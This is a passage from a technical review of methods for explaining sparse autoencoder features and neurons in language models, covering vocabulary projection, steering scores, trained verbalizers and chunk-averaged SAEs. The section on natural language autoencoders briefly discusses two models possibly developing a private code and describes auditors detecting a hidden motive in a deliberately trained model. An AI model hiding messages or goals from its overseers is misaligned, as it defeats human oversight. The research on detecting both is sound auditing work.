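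In April 2026, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, applied the same approach to neurons. A neuron that promotes several unrelated groups of words has a confusing list. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the neuron's weight vector w whose lists are dominated by a few tokens. It measures this with kurtosis, the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ over the logits z, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. For each direction v, it minimises

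loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours a list with a few very high or very low logits, the second keeps v close to w, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. After finding one direction, ROTATE masks its main tokens and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Each direction it finds is called a vocabulary channel.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the sentences that fit. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels were faithful, compared with 33% to 49% of SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

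On a separate measure of how much of a neuron's range of activations the channels explain, ROTATE scored 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for the SAE features and 0.20 for chance. In direct comparisons, descriptions made by merging all of a neuron's channel descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions made from activating texts.

These results are for layers chosen because their weights line up well with the vocabulary. Although ROTATE finds channels without running any text, the descriptions also drew on activating examples from a 2-million-token corpus. The comparison therefore supports using promoted words to separate a neuron's roles rather than to replace activating examples.

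Kurtosis doesn't show whether the tokens with the highest logits share a form or a meaning. Among 100,000 tokens with normally distributed logits, raising four to 30 standard deviations above the mean increases the kurtosis from 3 to about 33, whether the four are "refund", "Refund", "refunds" and "REFUND" or "refund", "reimbursed", "repaid" and "cashback".

### Does a good explanation score predict usefulness?

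Steering is the most obvious use for a feature's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature two scores based on its 20 most promoted tokens according to vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and find the listed token that the model then ranks highest. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary,

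P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature strengthened − P without it

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. One, in layer 8, fires on forms of "primary", and its list consists of the same forms, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it greatly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength it made the model write coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

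Most of the sampled features scored high on at most one of the two measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the model, and high output scores were common in the last third. An explanation that accurately predicts when a feature fires can therefore still be a poor guide to steering.

They then used the output score to select features on AxBench, a steering benchmark that gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

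| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares the last SAE row with AxBench's figures. Compared with the team's own measurement without selection, the scores rose by 86% and 21%. The selected average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the threshold, so selection doesn't help with steering towards those concepts. Selecting features by their effect on the output works, but asking the model in a prompt works about twice as well.

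*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, the ICLR 2026 study that found only a weak association between interpretability and steering, compared whole SAEs. Its 90 SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. The interpretability score was accuracy on a detection task, and the steering score followed AxBench. The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient:

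τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Over the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no association. The association was strongest (τ = 0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative among those with 520 or 820, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative values could easily be due to chance.

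The study also selected features by output effect, using a measure that ignores which words a feature promotes. If the k most likely next tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₖ, then

C = −(1/k) · Σⱼ log pⱼ

and the researchers prefer the features that change C most when strengthened. This raised average steering scores from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40. It beat selection by output score on all three models, by 13% to 41% on these averages.

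The paper reports that the link with interpretability vanishes after selection (τ = −0.07), but this figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. SAEs that steered well to begin with had less room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore shows only that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, and they could still be better for steering afterward.

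The explanation can also cause a low steering score. If the target concept comes from a description of the activating texts, the target for the "election year" feature would be "political events". Strengthening the feature might reliably make the model write "day" and "year", but a judge looking for political events would give it a low score. Scoring the same outputs against an output-based explanation would show how much of the gap comes from mislabelled features and how much from features that have little effect.

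### A list of promoted words is still surface form

An output-based explainer reads tokens, so it has to infer an idea from words, just as an explainer given activating texts does. Liu and Deng list the tokens promoted by several flagged features in Gemma 2 9B. One feature promotes "your" and words for it in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. These words have no spelling in common, so the list is reasonable evidence of a meaning. Another promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". A third promotes "Ex", "exh" and "EXC", which share only their first letters. The study counts all three as "semantic" under a definition based on coherence, which doesn't distinguish spelling from meaning.

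The top entries in a feature's list can also describe what activates the feature instead of what it promotes. Arad and colleagues found a feature whose list was nearly all forms of "contact" in several languages, with "lenses" near the bottom. Strengthening the feature made the model repeat "lenses". A similar feature listed forms of "mission" and produced "statement". Each fires on the first word of a common phrase and promotes the second. An explainer that summarised the first list as "contact and communication" would have described the trigger, using an idea that has little to do with contact lenses.

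Gemma may be especially prone to this confusion because it uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. A direction that represents "contact" as the current word can then look much like one that promotes "contact" as the next word. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors, so the confusion should be rarer there.

Some features can't be described by a list of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. A feature that promotes a formal tone would also be hard to recognise from separate tokens. A model trained to describe decoder directions in words would at least not need such a list.

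Measures of steering can have the same weakness as the lists. In addition to using AxBench, Arad and colleagues counted how often a steered text contained one of the feature's 20 listed tokens. A text that repeated "refund" would score highly for the "refund" feature, but one that said "the shop paid me back" would score zero if none of those words were listed.

A reword test for outputs could show whether a feature promotes an idea or only particular words. Researchers would strengthen the feature, prevent the model from writing any of the promoted tokens, and have a judge look for the idea in what it writes instead. If the model still wrote about shops paying customers back more often than without the intervention, that would suggest the feature promotes the idea. If the subject disappeared along with the blocked words, "makes the model say 'refund'" would be the better explanation.

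## Models trained to put a feature into words

Vocabulary projection turns a decoder direction into a list of words, but an explainer still has to guess what the words have in common. A language model may be able to describe the feature without this list, because its layers already turn vectors into text. Researchers can insert the feature's decoder direction into the model in place of a word and prompt the model to define that word in ordinary language. This step uses no activating texts, so a phrase that happens to recur in them can't skew the explanation.

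### Asking an untrained model

Early attempts used models with no special training. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the model's internal vector at "X" with a feature's scaled decoder direction. The answers were contradictory if the scale was too small and empty if it was too large, such as that "X" is a word used to refer to something specific. The best scale varied by feature, so the researchers generated answers at 32 scales and ranked them by how much of the direction reached a later layer and how certain the model was of its first word.

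The researchers compared the self-explanations with Neuronpedia's labels, which GPT-3.5 generated at the time from a few top examples. Using Llama 70B as the judge, they found that the two agreed for about half the features. They then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. When they accepted any self-explanation with the right meaning, only the self-explanation was correct for 33 features, and only Neuronpedia's label for 9. Under stricter marking, the figures were 20 and 21. The stricter round also counted more of Neuronpedia's labels as correct (60, up from 44), so the marking had changed in more than one way.

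A feature for "compile" shows why strictness mattered. It fires most strongly on that word and weakly on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, while the self-explanation gave its broader meaning. Another feature fires on words that start with "Char". The model offered definitions that fit "charity" and "charming", which don't reveal the shared spelling. When the researchers asked the model to repeat "X" four times instead, it partly recovered the spelling, so the same vector can produce a meaning or a spelling depending on the prompt.

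### Training on filtered labels

Training can remove the need to search for a scale. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of three sizes on decoder directions paired with Neuronpedia's labels. They first checked 200 random features from one SAE by hand. For 155, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Among the other 45 features, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

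They therefore had another language model, Qwen3-30B, filter the labels in two stages. A feature entered the training set only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of its examples and the specificity of its label, and if the label fit at least 87.5% of the examples. A stricter "gold" standard required 5 out of 5 on both scales.

The filter is itself biased against features that track a topic. Under its prompt, the judge must look at the most active token and must not reward a label that only describes the sentence or its broad topic. Different words count as consistent if they have the same meaning in context, so a feature for getting money back could pass. But a feature that follows a topic through a whole paragraph, whatever the individual words, would tend to fail, so the training set probably contains too few such features.

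To explain a feature, the method adds its direction v to the model's activations h at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + 0.2 · n · v / |v|

Here n is the average length of those activations, so the added vector is always a fifth of that length. In the largest model, the vector is added at layer 16, the layer on which the SAE was trained. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only the later layers, because changing the earlier ones could have changed what a direction at layer 16 represents. The answer can be at most 15 tokens long.

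A judge then decided whether each answer agreed with Neuronpedia's label. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed, for 1,000 unseen features that met the training standard and another 1,000 that met the gold standard.

| Features from | Model that explains them | Training standard | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SAE with 262,000 features | 27B, untrained | 1.6 | 1.2 |
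| | 27B, trained on 1,500 labels | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| | 27B, trained on 48,000 labels | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, SAE with 65,000 features | the same trained 27B | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B, trained on its own features | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| | trained 27B, through an adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B, trained on its own features | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| | trained 27B, through an adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 |

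The trained model also worked on features from a second SAE for the same layer without further training. To explain features of the smaller Gemma models, the researchers ran ordinary text through the small and large models and fitted a linear map W that predicts the large model's activations from the small one's. Multiplying a small model's decoder direction by W gives a vector that the large model can explain. This method needs no labels for the small model's features, and it did slightly better than training the 1B model to explain its own features.

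The scores show that a model can learn to identify a feature's subject, but not whether it can distinguish a word from its meaning. The judge is told to count two explanations as agreeing if they are synonyms, if one includes the other, or if they are strongly associated, so "the word 'refund'" would match "getting money back". The untrained baseline is also weaker than it could be, because it used a single fixed strength, and Kharlapenko and colleagues had found that untrained models need a different strength for each feature. A more useful comparison would test the new explanations and Neuronpedia's labels against the features' actual activations.

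### When the direct reading is more literal

Meng and colleagues also list cases in which the two explanations differ. These are six of them:

| Neuronpedia's label | SAEVerbalizer's explanation | What the top examples share |
|---|---|---|
| lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever | the word "forever" |
| introduces contingencies | sometimes | the word "sometimes" |
| describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty | the word "nasty" |
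| guessing or asking questions | guess what | mostly the phrase "guess what" |
| energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere | the word "lively" |
| utmost care, respect, or seriousness | utmost importance | the word "utmost" |

In the first four rows, the direct reading replaces an idea with a word or phrase, and the examples support the change. The explainer that wrote "lasting, enduring, eternal states" had probably seen "forever" in every passage, so it had adequate evidence but summarised it wrongly. Direct reading can therefore correct an explanation by changing it from a description of meaning to one of surface form, even though Meng and colleagues present their method as a remedy for superficial explanations.

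The explanations in the last two rows are less successful. The "lively" feature also fires in texts about debates and music, and the "utmost" feature also fires before "precision" and "responsibility". In both cases the model seems to have completed a common phrase when the single word would have been a more accurate explanation.

Even the "forever" case needs another test, because the supporting evidence comes only from top examples. The feature might respond more weakly to "eternal", as the "compile" feature did to its synonyms. A test could compare its responses to "They swore eternal friendship", which expresses the idea without the word, and "The queue took forever", where the word only means a long time. The cases are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often the method corrects a label and how often it makes one worse.

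It isn't clear why the direct readings are so literal. A direction from a quarter of the way through the model may still be close to the representation of the current word. The filter's focus on the most active token and the 15-token limit could also make the readings more literal.

Meng and colleagues also added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" at the same time. The model answered "love of coffee", so it can do more than look up a memorised label. But it also gives fluent answers for directions that are not features. When they reversed the direction for "lessons learned", the model answered "lesson plan". An ordinary SAE feature never has a negative activation, so the reversed direction doesn't correspond to anything this feature does. A sensible-sounding answer is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning. Patterns in the top sentences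 for random directions in BERT were weak evidence for the same reason.

### What the training labels pass on

SAEVerbalizer learns from labels that another model wrote after reading activating texts, and Meng and colleagues warn that it may inherit their errors. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found that a trained model can do better than its labels. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms the direction h before it enters the model:

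f(h) = α · h + b

The adapter consists of one number α and one vector b. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,097 trained parameters.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers had a model write texts from each explanation and checked whether the feature fired. It fired for 67% of the texts written from this adapter's explanations, 70% with a slightly larger adapter, and 50% with the original labels. However, the adapters had six attempts at each feature, and the labels reached 60% when the researchers added five paraphrases to each one to match. The adapters also did better than the labels on a detection test, though on the smaller Llama the best adapter only tied with them.

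One feature had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. Texts written from this label activated the feature 2% of the time, while texts written from the adapter's explanation, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it 100% of the time.

Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be more accurate than any single point. The comparison works for random errors but not for errors that are all in the same direction, which training can spread if they affect most of the labels. Suppose that 60% of the labels for features that respond to one word name the word, 40% name an idea, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the two groups. A model that always gives the most likely answer will name the word every time, so it will be right more often than its labels. If the proportions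 are reversed, it will name the idea every time and be wrong more often than its labels.

The adapter also learns what labels usually look like. The vector b, which is the same for every feature, accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the labels. When the researchers trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, it wrote accurate explanations in capital letters. A tendency to name ideas, or to name words, could also be learned through b. Researchers could test this by writing a literal and an abstract label for each training feature and training a separate adapter on each set. If the explanations of new features followed the training style, whether an explanation was literal or abstract would be weak evidence about the feature.

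Another remedy is to train on activations as well as labels. *SAEExplainer* starts by imitating Neuronpedia's labels, then generates several explanations per feature and has a model write texts from each. Training then favors explanations whose texts activate the feature strongly. The version that only imitated labels did worst on all three measures, and the first round of activation training raised the success rate of the written texts by 26%. For one feature, the explanation changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the tags for superscript.

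But like other tests that use text written from an explanation, this reward doesn't penalise an explanation for omitting other triggers. Activation training can correct labels that are too broad, but it may make them too narrow.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that learns mainly without labels. It uses three copies of a language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies activations. The second, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The third, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text counts as better the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

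The technical paper is by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. With V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, the two models together minimise the average of

| h − R(V(h)) |²

over many activations h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, writing several texts for each activation and becoming more likely to write those that lead to good reconstructions. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

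This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so two powerful models could develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the explanations' meaning rather than their exact wording.

The two models can produce readable text because they are first trained on ordinary summaries. For each training snippet, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The prompt's list of possible features starts with syntactic constraints, such as an unclosed parenthesis, and the prompt requires the last feature in each summary to describe the final token and its role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce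 unknown biases, and they found that the summaries' style survived the later training. So although the method doesn't train the models to imitate feature labels, the prompt still influences how they write.

The explanations also contain invented details. One explanation for a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Across many texts, claims about themes were correct more often than claims about specific details such as quotations. This makes it harder to use the method to tell form from meaning, since it is least reliable about exactly which words were present. It may be more useful for finding ideas. In a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, AI auditors with the new tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for auditors without the tool.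 SAE features revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea behind them.

An activation also combines many features. The activation at "refund" in "The shop gave me a refund" may encode the word itself, the idea of getting money back, the tone, and a prediction that a full stop comes next. A good explanation of the activation can mention all of these without showing which one a particular feature represents.

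### Putting SAE features into the verbalizer

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Neuronpedia blog post published ten days after Anthropic's release, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the activation verbalizer a single SAE direction instead of a whole activation. For some features, it wrote "passable" explanations that matched the top examples. They call the trial "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works.

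Researchers who train a verbalizer see three advantages in it. It costs less than a leading commercial model, and it avoids arbitrary choices about the explainer's prompt and examples. It also offers a different perspective, because its text is closer to a raw translation of the vector than to an answer about what some passages have in common. Some arbitrariness remains, though, because researchers still have to choose a prompt for the initial summaries. They make that choice once, during training, and it affects every feature.

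Lin and Chanin also tried three ways of scoring existing labels. The most obvious, passing a label through the reconstructor and comparing the result with the feature's direction, nearly always gave very low scores. One likely reason is that the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, and a feature is only a small part of one. It might help to reconstruct two texts that differ only in the label and subtract one result from the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar for the rabbit couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, which changed the rhyme in about half of their attempts.

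The other two scores, which use text embeddings to measure how similar a label is to the verbalizer's own explanation, worked somewhat better. Similarity was slightly more informative when Lin and Chanin used only the explanation's last paragraph, which describes the token itself, and not the two about its context. Neither score depends on when the feature fires, so a label that makes the same mistake as the explanation will still match it.

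### A small test of labels built from such texts

*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a later blog post, tested a different combination, called baez. It takes a feature's five strongest examples and cuts each one off at the token where the feature is most active. The activation verbalizer describes Gemma's whole activation at that token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes a label from the five descriptions, without the original texts. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the five texts, in EleutherAI's format. A third version used only the last paragraph of each description.

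The author tried all three methods on 40 random features from layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and scored the labels on each feature's sixth to fifteenth strongest examples. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for every method. On an embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer to texts that did not activate the feature than to texts that did.

The labels from baez still tended to describe syntax, with phrases such as "incomplete syntactic structures" and "truncated phrases requiring completion", while those written from the texts named particular tokens or small classes of them, such as currency symbols or the suffixes "-ifying" and "-ating". Both kinds describe form, so adding the verbalizer mostly replaced descriptions of tokens with descriptions of grammar and did not bring the labels closer to meaning.

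Cutting off the texts can't have caused this by itself. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activation at a token is the same whatever follows. A more likely cause is that the verbalizer tends to describe what the last token requires next, which it could have learned to do from the initial summaries. Almost any unfinished sentence requires a continuation, so when Claude looks for what five descriptions have in common, it will find that requirement even if the texts share nothing else.

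One feature did get a more abstract label from baez. Its three strongest examples are about earning money on Redbubble, a marketplace for printed products. Claude's label, based on the texts, mentioned tokens of the word "Redbubble" and common function words, while baez gave "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". The broader label also fits the fourth example, which seems to come from a honey shop. But neither label fits the seventh example, a software release note, or the eighth, which is about an Indian bandit.

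The author later judged the split between training and test examples inadequate, because labels written from the top five examples may not fit the weaker ones that follow. A bigger problem may be that most of the features have no clear pattern to describe. In an SAE that Meng and colleagues checked, from the same family but a different layer, 77.5% of features had no clear pattern even in their top examples. At that rate, only nine of the 40 features tested here would have one. If perfect labels scored 0.9 on those nine and 0.5 on the rest, they would average 0.59, so a test of this size could hardly distinguish a good method from a bad one.

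The post ends with an untested proposal that would help with this. Before labelling a feature, researchers would measure how similar its top examples are in the tokens up to the most active one, in the tokens after it, and in both together. If the examples weren't similar in any of these, the feature would go to a person instead of an automatic explainer. Researchers would have to choose the embeddings for this comparison carefully, because a feature for an idea expressed in many wordings could look like a feature with no pattern.

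## Autoencoders trained to find features of meaning

If most features are lexical, meaning they respond only to particular words, a better explainer will just name those words more accurately, and researchers who want features of meaning will have to train a different kind of SAE. Several groups have tried this since late 2025. Their experiments also test the common claim that ordinary SAEs learn lexical features because of their training objective.

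### What ordinary training rewards

For a text of T tokens, an ordinary SAE minimises a sum with one term per token:

loss = Σₜ ( |xₜ − x̂ₜ|² + λ · S(fₜ) )

Here xₜ is the model's activation at token t, x̂ₜ is the reconstruction, and S(fₜ) is the sparsity penalty on the features active there. No term involves two tokens, so the loss would stay the same if someone shuffled the stored activations. A feature that stays active through a passage on one subject earns nothing extra for doing so. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that minimising this sum amounts to assuming that the features at each token are independent of those at every other token:

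P(f₁, f₂, …) = P(f₁) · P(f₂) · …

Real activations are far from independent across tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the 500 preceding tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, although any 500 vectors would explain some of it.

A topic feature can still be worth learning, but the objective doesn't favour it over several features that each combine the topic with a particular word. For a 100-token complaint about a shop, an SAE could use one feature that is active throughout and a separate feature for each word, or it could use combined features such as "'refund' in a complaint" and "'the' in a complaint". The combined features need one activation per token instead of two, so if both versions reconstruct the text's activations equally well, sparsity favours the combined features, even though none of them is active throughout the complaint.

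Even ordinary features persist to some degree. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after such a feature fires, the model's later activations stay closer than usual to the feature's direction. The effect lasts longer in natural documents than in text spliced together from unrelated sentences. Ma and colleagues offer a rival explanation for lexical features. They attribute them to sparsity itself, and prove a version of their result for SAEs that keep only the largest activations. To tell whether sparsity or the reconstruction target is responsible, researchers have to change what the SAE reconstructs while keeping the sparsity the same.

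### Averaging over a chunk

Wang and colleagues came close to that experiment in September 2026. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at a time.

Three of the five read chunks instead of tokens. A chunk is a run of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 consecutive tokens. The researchers took two neighbouring chunks, A and B, from the same document and ran each through the model separately, so that neither could influence the other's activations. They then averaged the activations hₜ over the L tokens of each chunk:

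μ = (1/L) · Σₜ hₜ

The three designs differ in what they have to produce from this average. If R(μ) is the SAE's output, the main terms of the first two losses are

Mean-Chunk: |R(μ_A) − μ_A|²

Cross-Chunk: ½ · ( |R(μ_A) − μ_B|² + |R(μ_B) − μ_A|² )

Mean-Chunk reconstructs its own chunk, while Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring one. Joint-Chunk does both, using all its features to reconstruct its own chunk and only half of them to predict the neighbour.

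Averaging over a chunk of text weakens signals that appear at only a few tokens. Suppose that in a 128-token chunk the complaint contributes a strength of 1 in one direction at every token, and the word "refund" contributes 10 in another direction at a single token. In the average, the complaint still has strength 1, but "refund" has only 10/128, or about 0.08. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages over a whole turn of a conversation for the same reason and compares the average to a low-pass filter.

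Mean-Chunk can still learn lexical features, because a word that recurs 13 times in the chunk would be as strong as the complaint. Cross-Chunk should be less prone to this. If chunk A uses "refund" and chunk B uses "had my money returned", the complaint helps predict B but the word "refund" doesn't. However, anything else that persists from one chunk to the next also helps predict B, including markup, the language of the text, and a word the document keeps repeating.

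### The census of 1,000 features

To find out what the features represent, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from each SAE. For each feature, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read ten contexts that activated it strongly, all from different documents that the researchers had kept out of training. The judge did not know which SAE the feature came from or how strong the activations were. It assigned one of three levels:

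| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten contexts |
| 1 | One surface rule alone explains at least eight |
| 2 | A shared idea or function accounts for six or more better than any other explanation |

Surface rules cover particular words, set phrases, names, punctuation, markup, boilerplate, local grammar and the spelling of programming terms. A feature counted as semantic only if it reached level 2 and no single surface rule was sufficient. The judge also had to ignore "generic topical consistency", so that features would not get credit for a vague shared theme.

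The comparison included two token-level SAEs, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE. The Temporal SAE also reconstructs single tokens, but its training rewards some of its features for staying similar from one token to the next.

| SAE | What it reconstructs or predicts | Semantic features |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Each token | 17.2% |
| Temporal | Each token, with neighbouring tokens tied together | 16.8% |
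| Mean-Chunk | The chunk's average | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | The chunk's average and its neighbour's | 29.5% to 34.4% |

Averaging doubled the share, and with 1,000 features per SAE, chance can't explain a gap this large. The model, the text and the number of features were the same, so the training setup matters. Persistence seems to matter less than the claim about training suggests. The Temporal SAE's training rewards persistence directly, but it did no better than the ordinary SAE. Mean-Chunk, which is trained on one chunk at a time, did best of those in the table.

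Sparsity also differed. A token-level SAE can use about 128 features for each token, or over 16,000 activations for a 128-token passage, while Mean-Chunk can use only 128 for the whole passage. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of averaging from the effect of allowing fewer activations.

It is also unclear whether the gain in semantic features came from fewer lexical features or from fewer features with no pattern, because levels 0 and 1 both count as failures. A drop in patternless features is quite possible. If BatchTopK had as large a share of them as the Gemma SAE that Meng and colleagues checked by hand (77.5%), only about 5% of its features would be lexical.

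The rule for surface features can err in both directions. If the "refund" feature follows the idea but all ten of its strongest contexts contain the word, a surface rule is sufficient and the feature fails. If the feature follows the word, but only six of the contexts contain it and the other four are noise, the surface rule covers too few for level 1. "Getting money back" covers the same six, which is enough for level 2, so whether the feature passes depends on whether the judge considers a surface rule that covers six contexts "sufficient". Chunk features are harder to judge because no single token is responsible for an averaged activation. If a chunk feature follows the density of commas, a judge will notice the topic of the chunks more easily than the commas.

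### A test with the cues removed

Wang and colleagues also ran a reword test, which doesn't rely on a judge's view of what the feature means. It covered five patterns of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking (revising a choice after an obstacle). DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each pattern. The researchers used 400 of them to choose the best feature in each SAE and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. For each of the other 100, the model wrote two passages on the same topic, one that kept the reasoning but dropped cue words such as "wait", and one that kept cue words but dropped the reasoning.

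Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cues, compared with under 5% for either token-level SAE. This is the best evidence that averaging produces features that still activate when the text is reworded. But the test's design put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the cue words partly by looking at what activated those two SAEs and did not search for equivalent triggers of the chunk features.

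The combined score averages how often a feature detects reasoning without cues and how often it rejects cues alone. A feature that never fires detects nothing and rejects everything, so it scores 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%, both below that level, while three settings of Joint-Chunk scored 59.2% to 64.0%. The chunk features are therefore better detectors of reasoning than a feature that never fires, but not by a wide margin on average.

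Some of the gap also comes from how the test combines activations across a document. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's activations over chunks and reset the cutoff, the share of passages with only cues that its backtracking feature rejected rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it detected fell by 31 points.

### Tying neighbouring tokens together

The Temporal SAE comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, who start from the idea that meaning changes slowly through a text while syntax changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features as a high-level group and leave the rest as a low-level group. The training loss has three parts:

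loss = |x − x̂_high|² + |x − x̂_all|² + α · C

The high-level features must reconstruct the token as well as they can by themselves, and all the features together must reconstruct it better. The third part, C, compares neighbouring tokens. For N pairs of neighbours from different texts, let zᵢ be the high-level features at one token of pair i and zᵢ′ those at the token before it. With s for cosine similarity,

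C = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ] + the same term with the two tokens' roles swapped

The loss falls when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. Without this comparison, the autoencoder could minimise the loss by giving every token the same high-level features.

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the features had learned by training simple classifiers on them, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The classifiers had to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did better than ordinary ones on the first two tasks and as well or slightly worse on the third. The high-level features also changed more smoothly from token to token than the low-level ones, but the loss function trains them to do this.

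Meaning and syntax separated only partly. The high-level group contained more information about subject than the low-level group, but the paper's appendix reports that syntactic information was spread equally over both. This follows from the first part of the loss, because a group of features that has to reconstruct each token by itself must encode which word it is.

Results from one variant suggest that the high-level features reflect the particular passage as much as its subject. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy in predicting which question a token came from rose by 0.11, while accuracy for part of speech fell by 0.10 and accuracy for subject barely changed (−0.02). Names, layout and repeated vocabulary can all identify a passage without capturing its meaning.

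Later studies got weaker results with the same design. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* retrained this type of autoencoder and found that the high-level and low-level features did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted, and that the high-level features separated subjects only to a limited extent. In the small model Pythia-160M, the high-level features were less smooth than the low-level ones, the reverse of the original result. The census figure of 16.8% is also discouraging, but it covers the whole SAE. If 40% of high-level features and 11% of low-level ones were semantic, the total would still be 16.8%. Running the census on each group separately would show whether the loss produces semantic features in the group it applies to.

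### Does the model use these features?

Averaging word vectors over a chunk would reveal its topic without any processing by a language model, so an SAE trained on averaged activations may find topics that are present in the text but play no part in the model's computation. Training the same chunk-level SAE on the model's input embeddings, and on a network with random weights, would help test for this. Averaging also produces artificial activations. When Der and colleagues passed averaged activations through an SAE trained on single tokens, its error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 on the tokens themselves.

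The papers test this objection only indirectly, by pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 features and found that Temporal features changed the subject of the output while keeping it more coherent than ordinary SAE features did. When pushed strongly, a Temporal feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the ordinary SAE's feature produced a string of repeated digits.

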